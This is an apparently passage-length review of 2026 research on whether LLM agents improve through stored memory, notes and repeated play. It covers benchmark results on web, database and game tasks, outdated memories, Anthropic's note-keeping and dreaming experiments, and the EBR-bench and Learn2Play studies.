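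Lessons from failures seem to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.5% of the shopping tasks with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. But adding failures to AWM lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, presumably because following a routine extracted from a failed attempt tends to repeat the failure.

The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on those tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated better and worse judges and found that accuracies from 70% to 90% gave similar results. This is surprising, because the quality of feedback mattered so much in the experiments on retries. A sensible lesson may stay useful even when the judge has misread the outcome, or the agent may pay little attention to the details of the lessons.

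More attempts at each task also produced better lessons. In one version, the agent made five attempts, and the model compared them before writing any lessons. A single attempt chosen at random then succeeded 53.0% of the time on the shopping tasks, up from 49.7%.

Ouyang and colleagues also describe a lesson that became more sophisticated as the agent gained experience. It began as a tip about finding the right navigation links. Later versions added checking for simple mistakes, then using search filters, and finally comparing what the agent had found with what the task required. This looks like the beginnings of strategic skill, but it is a single example they hand-picked.

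### Does the content of the advice matter?

If an agent learns from stored advice, replacing the advice with nonsense should make it perform worse. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four memory systems, using 13 models and nine benchmarks. Besides ReasoningBank and Dynamic Cheatsheet, they tested ExpeL, which stores successful trajectories and advice, and G-Memory, which does the same for teams of agents.

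The researchers altered the trajectories and the advice separately. For trajectories, they deleted the content but left the heading, shuffled the steps, or replaced them with trajectories from unrelated tasks. For advice, they deleted the content, garbled some of the words, or replaced it with strings of punctuation or irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."

Altering trajectories usually lowered scores much more than altering advice. A team of agents using G-Memory and the model Qwen3-235B solved 78.4% of the ALFWorld tasks. Its score fell to 47.8% when unrelated trajectories replaced the curated examples, but only to 77.6%, a loss of one task out of 134, when punctuation replaced the advice. Newer models showed the same pattern. Shuffling the steps of the team's own saved trajectories lowered GPT-5.2's score on ALFWorld from 75.4% to 47.0%. Claude Sonnet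 4.6 scored 53% on HotPotQA with its ExpeL memory intact, and between 47% and 56% when Zhao and colleagues altered the advice.

An agent that has both trajectories and advice in memory might simply prefer the trajectories. ReasoningBank stores only advice, so Zhao and colleagues used it on WebArena to test whether an agent uses advice when it has no trajectories. Removing the advice lowered the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four groups of tasks. Replacing it with irrelevant remarks or punctuation made little difference, and sometimes raised the score slightly. Punctuation contains no lessons about the tasks, so some of the benefit must come from having a block of "experience" in the prompt at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent responds to the block's format.

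The experiment probably overstates the difference between trajectories and advice. Garbling a few words of a tip leaves most of it readable, so the agent may still follow it. Trajectories also show the right form for each command, and shuffled or unrelated ones may mislead the agent. When Zhao and colleagues simply deleted the content of the Qwen3 team's own saved trajectories, its score fell by only 6.8 points. But these points don't easily explain the results with punctuation.

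Advice sometimes changes what an agent does for the worse. Zhao and colleagues looked at WebArena tasks that an agent completed without advice but failed with it. In one, a user wanted the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent with advice typed the brand into the search box but apparently never submitted the search. It saw unrelated products, used a tip about what to do when a search finds nothing, and told the user there were no Anker chargers. Without the advice, the agent pressed Enter and found them.

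In most of Qwen3-32B's failures, the advice had distracted the agent from the user's request. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more likely to follow the advice too rigidly or to jump to a conclusion. Zhao and colleagues also estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of several Qwen3 models. The advice had little influence at any stage of processing, while the record of the current task had by far the most in the later stages.

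On some tests, stored experience of any kind makes no difference. Qwen3-32B answered 62% of one set of factual questions correctly with its memory intact, and 63% to 65% after each alteration to the stored trajectories or advice. Models already know a lot about such subjects from training.

### Full records against condensed ones

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They gave agents either a set of trajectories or the advice that AWM, Dynamic Cheatsheet or ACE had distilled from the same experience. They used ALFWorld and also AppWorld, where agents write code to carry out errands in simulated phone apps. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

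| Memory | ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | AppWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 79 | 52 | 68 |
| All trajectories | 90 | 92 | 59 | 66 |
| ACE | 79 | 73 | 52 | 74 |
| AWM | 65 | 81 | 52 | 68 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 58 | 81 | 52 | 64 |

Trajectories were much better on ALFWorld, where tasks are short and follow a few patterns. On AppWorld the differences were smaller, and ACE did best with Claude Haiku 4.5. The advantage for trajectories conflicts with the WebArena results, where ReasoningBank's advice beat stored trajectories. Zhang and colleagues did not include ReasoningBank in this comparison, and they put every stored entry in the prompt, which avoids retrieving the wrong one. The reason may simply be that a record of a long website session contains too much irrelevant detail to make a good example.

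Full records eventually outgrow the context window, so an agent has to condense them, and doing so repeatedly can hurt its performance. On WebShop, the simulated shop, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with workflows from 8 past examples but only 20% of the time with workflows from 128, no better than without memory.

With notes, GPT-5.4 even got worse at problems it could already solve. Zhang and colleagues chose 19 coloured-grid puzzles it had solved without notes, then had it update its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solution available. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. Choosing puzzles it had already solved exaggerates the drop, because some of those first successes were partly luck. A larger test, with ten runs on 33 puzzles, largely avoids this problem. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without notes and 38.5% with notes after ten rounds of updates.

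Much of the problem came from rewording old notes. In another test on these puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it could rewrite its notes freely, 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them, and 76.6% with the full trajectories. Each rewrite can lose a condition or a detail, and the next rewrite starts from the version without it.

### Remembering is not the same as using

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a set of more than 700 tasks that unfold over several sessions. For example, an agent might buy the cheapest suitable camera in one session and then, in the next, have to choose a lens that fits it. In another task, the agent plans a trip for one traveller, and then more travellers join who want to share some activities and change others. The later requests don't repeat the earlier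 details, so the agent has to remember them and work out what they imply, whereas many memory tests ask an agent to recall a fact from a long conversation.

Agents that score close to the maximum on LoCoMo, a popular test of recall, completed few of the tasks in MemoryArena, whether they used long context windows or separate memory systems. High scores on recall tests are therefore weak evidence that an agent can use its memory in real work. But MemoryArena mostly tests whether an agent can keep track of one long project, for example by remembering which camera it bought, rather than whether it becomes a better shopper.

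*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) measured how often agents ignore retrieved information. In 55 test episodes, the text that the harness retrieved for the agent contained the correct, up-to-date value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Improving the retrieval made almost no difference, because the agent already had the right information.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMemBench*, tested memory both within one episode and across episodes. In the cross-episode tests, an agent worked through related tasks and updated its memory after each one. The tasks involved applying newly supplied knowledge, using software tools, searching the web and doing household chores in ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues compared 15 memory methods, including AWM, ACE and ReasoningBank, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2.

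No method was best everywhere. Memory helped most when the tasks were hard or when the agent's current context lacked information it needed. Searching stored text worked well for knowledge questions. Saved procedures worked better for tasks that required actions, but only when the past experience had the same structure as the new task. Models that read the full history were also competitive.

Within a single episode, memory systems were better at keeping facts than at updating them. On one test of long conversations, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 32% of the questions with the history in its context window and 52% with Mem0, a system that stores individual facts. When newer facts had replaced older ones, it correctly answered 65% of simple questions from the full text, but at most 54% with any memory system. On questions that combined several updated facts, no memory system scored above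 7%.

### When stored facts go out of date

Outdated memory is dangerous because it looks as relevant as it did when it was true. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated this with sequences of 160 tasks in which the right tool changed without warning. During the period when the right tools had all changed, an agent that kept every memory entry succeeded on 21.0% of the tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. A version of the experiment with real files gave almost the same result, 20.3% against 29.8%.

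Zhou and colleagues give a condition for when this happens. Let s be the chance that the harness retrieves an outdated entry, f the chance that the agent follows it, and b the benefit from entries that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

s × f > b

For example, suppose the harness retrieves an outdated entry for half of all tasks and the agent follows it 60% of the time. Outdated entries then lower the success rate by 30 percentage points, and the rest of the memory must raise it by at least that much to make up for the loss.

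These simulations used a simple program in place of the language model, so they do not show how often a real agent follows outdated notes. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, which had to cross a map containing deadly squares. With outdated notes about the map, it succeeded in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%, compared with 28.8% and 28.0% without notes. The notes seem to have made it overconfident, since its fatal runs took only about half as many steps as a successful crossing.

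An agent may follow an old note even when better information is available. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) gave small Qwen models a reliable tool and an outdated note, and the note could still lead them to the wrong answer. Making the note look more recent increased the harm for the larger of these models. In a separate test without the tool, the two larger models almost never followed the note when the conflict was explicit, while the two smaller ones followed it half the time.

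The obvious remedy is to remove entries that are no longer true. Zhou and colleagues' proposed system, TEPA, labels each entry with its subject, such as which tool to use for a type of file. When repeated results contradict an entry, the system moves it to an archive that the agent does not normally search. This raised success to 95.0% in the simulations, and most of the remaining errors occurred in the first few tasks after the change.

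DeepSeek V4 Flash correctly answered 58.3% of questions about changing facts when every memory entry was kept, and 89.0% with TEPA. Simply replacing each old fact with the new one also gave 89.0%. TEPA scored only 4% on questions that linked several facts. In a simulation of changing user preferences, an improved version of TEPA removed the harm from memory but did no better overall than having no memory.

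Archiving old entries is safer than overwriting them, because the agent may need the history later. In *PACMI* (2026), a system that had a language model rewrite memories in place answered only 42% of questions about how things used to be. Even a model that recognises an outdated memory may not act on the updated one, as *STALE* (2026) found when it tested models on 400 situations in which new information undermined an old memory.

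### When stored lessons transfer

Stored lessons are most likely to help when the new task closely resembles the old ones, but even a small difference can make them unhelpful. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave an agent puzzles from one family. Its notes kept working on exact repeats, but its performance collapsed on simple variations. On ALFWorld, notes from one type of household task had lost the conditions under which they applied, and they misled an agent on a closely related type, for example one that differed in whether an object had to be cleaned before it was placed.

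Notes became too general faster when they mixed lessons from many kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of keeping notes over a sequence of 15 simple science tasks. One agent made fresh notes for each task, while the other combined its notes from all the tasks so far. The combined notes accumulated overly general entries about five times as fast, and the agent using them finished 203 points behind. An agent may therefore do better with separate notes for each kind of task.

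Lessons also need checking, because one bad entry can do a lot of harm. In one store of shopping workflows, a single routine made the agent more likely to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything. Deleting that routine raised the success rate. An agent can look for bad entries by tracking what happens when it uses them, as Sarukkai and colleagues did, or by testing them in advance. The improved version of TEPA tries each new entry on three tasks: one it should help with, one where following it would be wrong, and one that is unrelated. The agent uses the entry only if it helps with the first task and at least 60% of the trials go well. Testing in advance is practical only where the agent can easily run trials and see the results.

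There is much less evidence that stored lessons help with unfamiliar tasks. With ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed one more of WebArena's 29 multi-website tasks than it did without memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two more, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed one more. Ouyang and colleagues present these small gains as a sign that the lessons transfer. They also used Mind2Web, another collection of web tasks, which includes a group meant to test how well agents generalize to new kinds of website. On that group, ReasoningBank raised the share of correct individual steps from 31.9% to 36.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 35.0% to 38.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither model got every step right on more than 2% of the tasks, with or without memory.

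## Are newer models better at keeping notes that help them later?

Newer models seem to keep better notes. In Anthropic's tests, recent Claude models usually checked a guess before saving it as a rule and read their notes before starting work, which an older model often failed to do. But better notes have not brought steadily larger gains from experience. In outside tests, some newer models gained less than older ones, and the choice of harness mattered at least as much as the model.

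### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, CL-Bench (unrelated to another benchmark of the same name), covers six kinds of work: maintaining software, querying a database, monitoring radio signals, studying disease outbreaks, forecasting sales and playing poker. The problems in each task share a hidden structure, such as the layout of the code or the habits of the poker opponents, so what an agent learns about it from one problem can help with the next. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the work was realistic and that an agent could learn something from it.

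In the radio task, the agent receives 90 scans of a band of frequencies and, after each one, reports which parts of the band are in use. Transmitters can fall silent for long periods, so the agent needs to remember earlier scans to report them all. In one example, the seventh scan picked up two transmitters, but the right report also included a third, which had appeared in two of the first six scans.

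The benchmark measures how much better an agent does with its past experience than without it, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalized gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

If the maximum score is 1, an agent that rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and one that rises from 0.8 to 0.9 both have a normalized gain of 50%. Without this adjustment, a strong model would seem to learn little just because it started near the maximum.

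The table shows selected results as percentages, averaged over the six domains. The reward column uses a different zero point, the score of GPT-5.4 without memory, so its values can be negative.

| How the agent kept its experience | Model | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
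| Full history in the context window | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 |
| Full history in the context window | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 |
| Full history in the context window | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 |
| Its own running notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 |
| Its own running notes | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Separate facts (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| Playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 |

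Newer models did not reliably gain more from experience. Gemini 3 Flash gained clearly more than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out three months later. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also finished ahead of the later Opus 4.7, though that difference is within the margin of error. Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

Keeping the full history usually worked better than writing notes. With GPT-5.4, the playbook produced less than half the gain of the full history and cost more than three times as much to run. Mem0 was the exception, matching the full history's gain at about the same cost. These sequences had at most 90 problems, so the result may not hold for longer work.

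The best system, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, learned mainly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring. In the database task, much of its gain over the control arose because the control often scored zero. It learned almost nothing in poker, software maintenance or the disease studies. The poker result matters most for strategic skill, because doing well at poker depends on working out how opponents play and adapting to them.

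### Why early beliefs persist

Asawa and colleagues describe agents that formed a wrong belief early and kept it even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. In the disease studies, agents seem to have relied on misleading correlations. Agents also tended to give too much weight to the most recent problems and to forget earlier lessons when they applied again.

The researchers separated these two weaknesses by changing the conditions partway through each task. An agent's gain on the first problem after a change measures how much of its old knowledge it can still use, and its gain on the following problems measures how quickly it learns the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on the first problem after a change, so most of its learning came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with running notes carried over the most knowledge from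 one set of conditions to the next but was slower to learn new information.

The experiments do not show why wrong beliefs last. The cause may be the same as with mistaken reflections. For example, an agent that has misread a database column may blame its arithmetic for the error and keep using the column in every later query.

### Better notes from later Claude models

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from a related difficulty, which is that an agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, describes how Anthropic tested successive Claude models on the database task from Continual Learning Bench. The model answered each question in a fresh session, then learned the correct answer and could save notes to a folder, which was all that carried over to later questions.

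To learn well from a wrong answer, the agent has to record the failure, guess the cause, test the guess and save the result as a rule. Anthropic found that later models completed more of these steps.

| Model | What its notes contained |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered files of untested guesses |
| Opus 4.7 | One reference document that began to separate checked facts from unchecked ones |
| Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed, and corrections after mistakes |
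| Opus 5 | Mostly rules with the evidence for them, past answers and warnings about pitfalls |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Tested rules for answering future questions |

박정환's Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), gives the average rewards for the newest models. Opus 5.5 rose from 0.655 without memory to 0.838 with it, Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833, and Opus 5 from 0.564 to about 0.82. If the maximum reward is 1, memory gave Opus 5 about 60% of the possible improvement and each of the two newer models about 53%. The newer models were better at the task, but they did not gain more from their notes than Opus 5 did.

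The older models did worse partly because of their habits. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so about 90% of the time without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses, its score nearly doubled, so it evidently had much of the ability it needed but wasn't using it.

Results from Asawa and colleagues also support this. They ran Sonnet 4.6 on the database task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which kept all the questions in one continuous conversation, and it achieved 43.6% of the possible improvement. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but Sonnet 4.6 could clearly learn about the database when the harness kept the record for it. Later models seem to have improved most at deciding what to save and remembering to look at it. This skill is partly separate from general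 ability, because a developer can supply some of it with one sentence of instructions.

More detailed instructions can hurt stronger models' performance. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 did well when Anthropic told them only that a memory folder was available, but they lost most of the benefit of memory when told to record only failures. In the ReasoningBank experiments, lessons from failures helped when the agent also kept lessons from successes. An agent that records only failures has no record of queries that worked, so it probably has to rediscover which table holds the prices.

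### Pokémon Red

Anthropic also gave its models a notes folder while they played *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game in which players earn badges by defeating a series of opponents. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. Fable 5 had written ten files, nine in two folders and a summary file outside them, and won four badges. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду* (2026) reports that the notes totaled about 978,000 characters for Sonnet 3.7 and 43,400 for Fable 5.

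机器之心 attributes the difference to how Sonnet 3.7 kept its notes. The model made a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. The game kept changing, so these records went out of date and the model spent more and more time managing them. Around step 10,000 it began its fourth "main" folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without moving in the game.

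Fable 5 saved goals, routes, plans for major battles and methods that had worked. It did not write down what the screen already showed, such as its money or position. Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes, revised them as it played and finished the game.

Some of the saved methods may still be wrong, even when the notes are short and well organized. After failing seven times to catch an easy Pokémon, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then saved a rule to change the timing after three failures. But catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so one success is little evidence that the timing made any difference.

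The game is also a poor test of whether the notes caused the progress. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with Sonnet 3.7, a much weaker model, rather than comparing the same agent with and without its notes. The public runs of Claude playing Pokémon do not answer the question either. *a year late claude finally beats pokemon* points out that the harness changed between versions, and that some changes removed help that earlier models had received.

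Fable 5's training probably included a good deal of information about Pokémon. *The Brave Wanderer*, a blog post by an outside tester, attributes half of the model's fluency in *FireRed*, a remake of the same game, to memorized walkthroughs. The model wrote down the name of one item 141 turns before the game showed it. A model with this much information from training can keep fewer notes, because it doesn't need to record much of what an unprepared player would.

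### Dreaming

Wrong notes can mislead later sessions. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers that found less work on correcting or discarding information than on accumulating and retrieving it.

Anthropic's remedy is a process it calls dreaming. Between sessions, a model compares the notes with the full logs, corrects mistakes, merges duplicates and reorganizes what remains. The model's weights do not change. The idea builds on "sleep-time compute", a proposal from the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, to use a model's idle time to prepare information it will need later.

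机器之心 describes an example from *Pokémon Red*. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier route. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark but wrongly noted that the building was on the eastern side. When Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and recorded Mt. Moon as finished. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. It decided that it had walked too far west and did not question the note.

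Anthropic then continued the game with and without a round of dreaming. During dreaming, Claude compared the note with the logs, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, Claude walked back to the mountain, crossed it and reached the next city. With the original note, Claude fell back to the earlier route three times, retreated to a town before the mountain and never reached the city.

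Both runs used the same model and started from the same memory folder, so comparing them was a good test of whether one wrong note mattered. But it was only one example, and it does not show how often dreaming finds an error or introduces a new one. The logs also happened to contain the evidence needed to correct the note. Rereading logs may not help an agent that has drawn a wrong conclusion from accurate but incomplete observations.

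The same process can produce a set of linked pages on a large body of documents. Anthropic tried this on about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. As the number of dreaming sessions increased from 2 to 128, the share of grading criteria met by answers based only on the pages rose from 13% to 48%. A model with only a search tool met 53%, and one with both the pages and search met 61%. The extra sessions clearly made the pages more useful, but the test had only 25 questions. The gain also came from studying documents rather than from practice at a task.

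The pages were more useful when answers required combining several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, they raised the score from 73% with search alone to 87%. They gave no clear benefit on another task where one document usually contained the answer. In one case, Claude turned ten documents into 68 pages that were together 1.77 times as long as the originals.

Claude came closer to learning from failure on one legal task. The first set of pages led to a report that covered only 41 of 57 required facts, because several agents had been overwriting one another's entries in a shared table. Claude reviewed the failure, changed the instructions for building pages, and rebuilt the set with a separate page for each contract. The next report covered more of the facts. Claude improved its method of taking notes as well as the notes themselves, though only on the same task.

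### PAST-Bench and the role of the harness

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, and its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* advertises the company's latest models as better organized and more selective in what they save. Asawa and colleagues independently confirm that Claude models can benefit from experience, but the newest they tested was Opus 4.7. The evidence that Opus 5 and its successors keep better notes comes from Anthropic's own experiments.

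In *PAST-Bench*, another outside test of older models, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave agents 204 episodes in 26 scenarios, with each episode in a fresh session. The agent might learn a user's preference, a procedure or a correction in an early episode, and a later episode tested whether it used that information without a reminder. They compared each test episode with a control in which the agent's memory had been wiped. Other episodes contained outdated or irrelevant memories, to check that the agent was not succeeding through a shortcut.

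All seven models scored higher with memory when they ran in the same harness, Hermes. The table shows the difference in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Remembering facts | Reusing procedures | Looking up stored information | Using corrections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
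| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Most of the gain came from remembering facts and using corrections. The gains from reusing a procedure, which is closer to having a skill, were much smaller. The larger Claude model again gained no more than the smaller one.

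Changing the harness made more difference than changing the model. With MiniMax-M2.7, memory produced average gains of 0.12 or 0.13 in three harnesses but a loss of 0.08 in a fourth, Agent-Zero. In weak runs in Hermes, Xue and colleagues found that agents often made a plan without consulting their notes. Sometimes an agent recorded a correction but read the old version in the next session. In both cases, the agent failed to use information it already had, as Sonnet 4.6 did in Anthropic's database test.

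Xue and colleagues then changed Hermes to address these failures. One change made the agent check its memory before answering any question that depended on earlier sessions. The average gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17, but only because the agent's score without memory fell even more than its score with memory, which dropped from 0.66 to 0.55. A learning gain can therefore be misleading unless researchers also report the agent's scores.

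With all five changes together, the agent scored 0.66 with memory, the same as before. Its gain from corrections doubled from 0.12 to 0.24, although that figure varied a good deal between runs. The agent no longer gained anything from saved procedures. The same changes slightly reduced the average gains of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so a harness that helps one model use its notes may not help another.

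## Do agents improve at unfamiliar games by playing them repeatedly?

The best agents improve at unfamiliar games when they play them repeatedly. They learn short games with a hidden rule more reliably than long games that depend on strategy, and they often settle too early for a method that works fairly well. In one 2026 benchmark, agents did not improve over as many as 30 plays of a board game, while in another they made large gains within ten attempts at newly invented games. Newer models have since begun to learn the board game too, so the two results conflict less than they first seemed to.

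### Thirty plays without improvement

In the board game Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness, deals with obstacles and pursues objectives. Ou and Burnham (2026), in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, turned it into EBR-bench, a test of learning from experience run by the research group Epoch AI. They chose the game because it is obscure, so models had probably not memorized it. It also consists mostly of cards and text, so models that read images poorly can still play. The benchmark covers only the opening part of the game, which takes a person two to four hours.

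The agents had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could keep notes. They played 10 or 30 times and knew that only the last 20% of their plays would count, so they could experiment in the earlier ones. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over 30 plays, far below the 20 of 21 objectives that one experienced player completed. Newer models outscored those from a year earlier, but only because they started with higher scores.

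The agents' main tactical weakness was taking too much fatigue, a form of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue a round and so gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, which left them about 7.7 rounds, and random play takes 3.5, which leaves 5.3. The agents went after objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were hurting them. They did not learn to correct this in 30 plays, even though fatigue is visible in every round and the remedy is easy to state in a note.

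The agents also explored very little. Before each play, the player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. The most important choices define 32 types of deck, but each model used one type for 50% to 100% of its practice plays. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wasted some of its practice, ending plays 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the plays that counted.

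Ou and Burnham then gave the agents a strategy guide containing all the advice that an experienced player could think of. With it, the agents completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which Ou and Burnham considered modest for something close to an answer key. They later replaced it with a guide that recommended a specific deck and gave step-by-step instructions, which helped more. The first result therefore understated how much the agents could do with good advice, although following a list of steps is also easier than applying general advice in the middle of a game.

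### Newer models and the board game

The finding of no improvement is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's regularly updated page, describes a better measure of learning. In one set of runs, the agent plays eight practice games and then two scored games. In the other, it plays only the two scored games and has to do its best from the start. Each run is judged by the better of its two scored games, and the learning score is the difference between the two sets. The runs without practice therefore serve much like a memory-wiped control.

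At the end of July, these learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had completed five more objectives with practice than without it in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two to three. In August, Epoch had changed the agents' instructions to make it clearer that they had to discover the 21 objectives themselves. That probably doesn't explain the gains, because clearer instructions should also help agents without practice. However, runs of 18 plays did hardly better than runs of ten, and Epoch stopped doing them.

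Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, thought the test made learning harder than necessary. It found that agents left contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes, and it suggested making them reorganize the notes regularly. Epoch declined because it wants to measure whether a model reorganizes its notes unprompted. Epoch accepts that other set-ups might produce more learning, so the gains of two to five objectives are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

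In September, scores jumped because GPT-6 Astra had worked out how to exploit one card that lets a player avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. Astra completed every objective in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that lists that researcher's reports. Earlier models had used the card without seeing its full potential, and the best human player had exploited it too. Epoch AI then banned the card to measure broader learning rather than the discovery of a single trick. The perfect scores are also weak evidence of learning from practice, since an agent can look up cards before its first game.

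*AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that leading models went within months from barely winning the card game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. The improvement was from one model to another, so it doesn't show what any one of them learns by playing.

### Learning invented games

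The other benchmark, Learn2Play Bench, has 20 text games that Li and colleagues invented, including the ones about the king with hidden tastes and the haunted inn. An agent gets ten episodes at each of the five hardest games and five at each of the others, and it plays the whole sequence three times, starting from scratch each time. Ten of the games are identical in every episode, while the other ten change visible details between episodes, such as the menu or the guests, but keep the same underlying rule.

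Li and colleagues convert each score to a percentage of a reference score, usually the best possible one, and average the three runs. They then measure learning in two ways. For a game with T episodes and an average score y(t) in episode t,

learning gain = average of the last k scores − average of the first k scores

where k is 3 or half of T rounded down, whichever is smaller. The learning slope is the steepness of the straight line that best fits all the scores:

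learning slope = sum of (t − t_mean) × (y(t) − y_mean) / sum of (t − t_mean)²

An agent that scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 60 has a learning gain of 35 points, because its last two scores average 60 and its first two average 25. Its slope is 11 points per episode. The overall figures count each hard game three times, so that the five hard games together carry the same weight as the fifteen others.

The table shows selected results. OpenCode and Claude Code are coding agents whose harnesses let the model run programs and consult earlier episodes. The other rows use a simpler harness that prompts the model for one action at a time.

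| Model | How it kept its experience | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | OpenCode | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Full histories in the prompt | 48.2 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No memory between episodes | 36.6 | −5.1 |
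| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 50.2 | 17.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Full histories in the prompt | 48.0 | 16.9 |
| Kimi K3 | No memory between episodes | 31.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenCode | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No memory between episodes | 30.5 | −0.1 |

The leading models gained 21 to 25 points in OpenCode, while agents without memory gained nothing. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents without memory also had a simpler harness. But within that harness, giving agents full histories raised the learning gain by about 16 points for both Opus 5 and Kimi K3, so those agents certainly learned from experience. One agent without memory had a learning gain of −5.1, which gives an idea of the noise, since it had nothing to forget. Its later games may have been slightly harder, or it may just have been unlucky.

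An agent can have a high learning gain and still play poorly. GPT-5 Mini gained 9.2 points in OpenCode but scored lower on average there than without memory in the simpler harness. Kimi K3 showed the opposite pattern with the EvoTest method, which rewrites the agent's instructions after each episode. It averaged 48.0, the same as with full histories, but its learning gain was only 1.8. It may have learned most of what it needed after the first episode, in which case the formula would subtract most of that improvement.

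Some agents improved their methods as well as their knowledge. In Model Auditor, the player has to work out the rules of a hidden machine and predict its output. In its fourth episode, one Opus 5 agent began writing programs to search for the rules. In the fifth, it also checked whether any other rules would fit the same evidence. It got full marks in both episodes. In Haunted Inn, the agent that had run out of safe rooms for its last guest wrote that it needed to keep some free, and did so in the next episode. Its score rose from 100 to 115 out of 200, although the guests had also changed.

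### The effect of the harness

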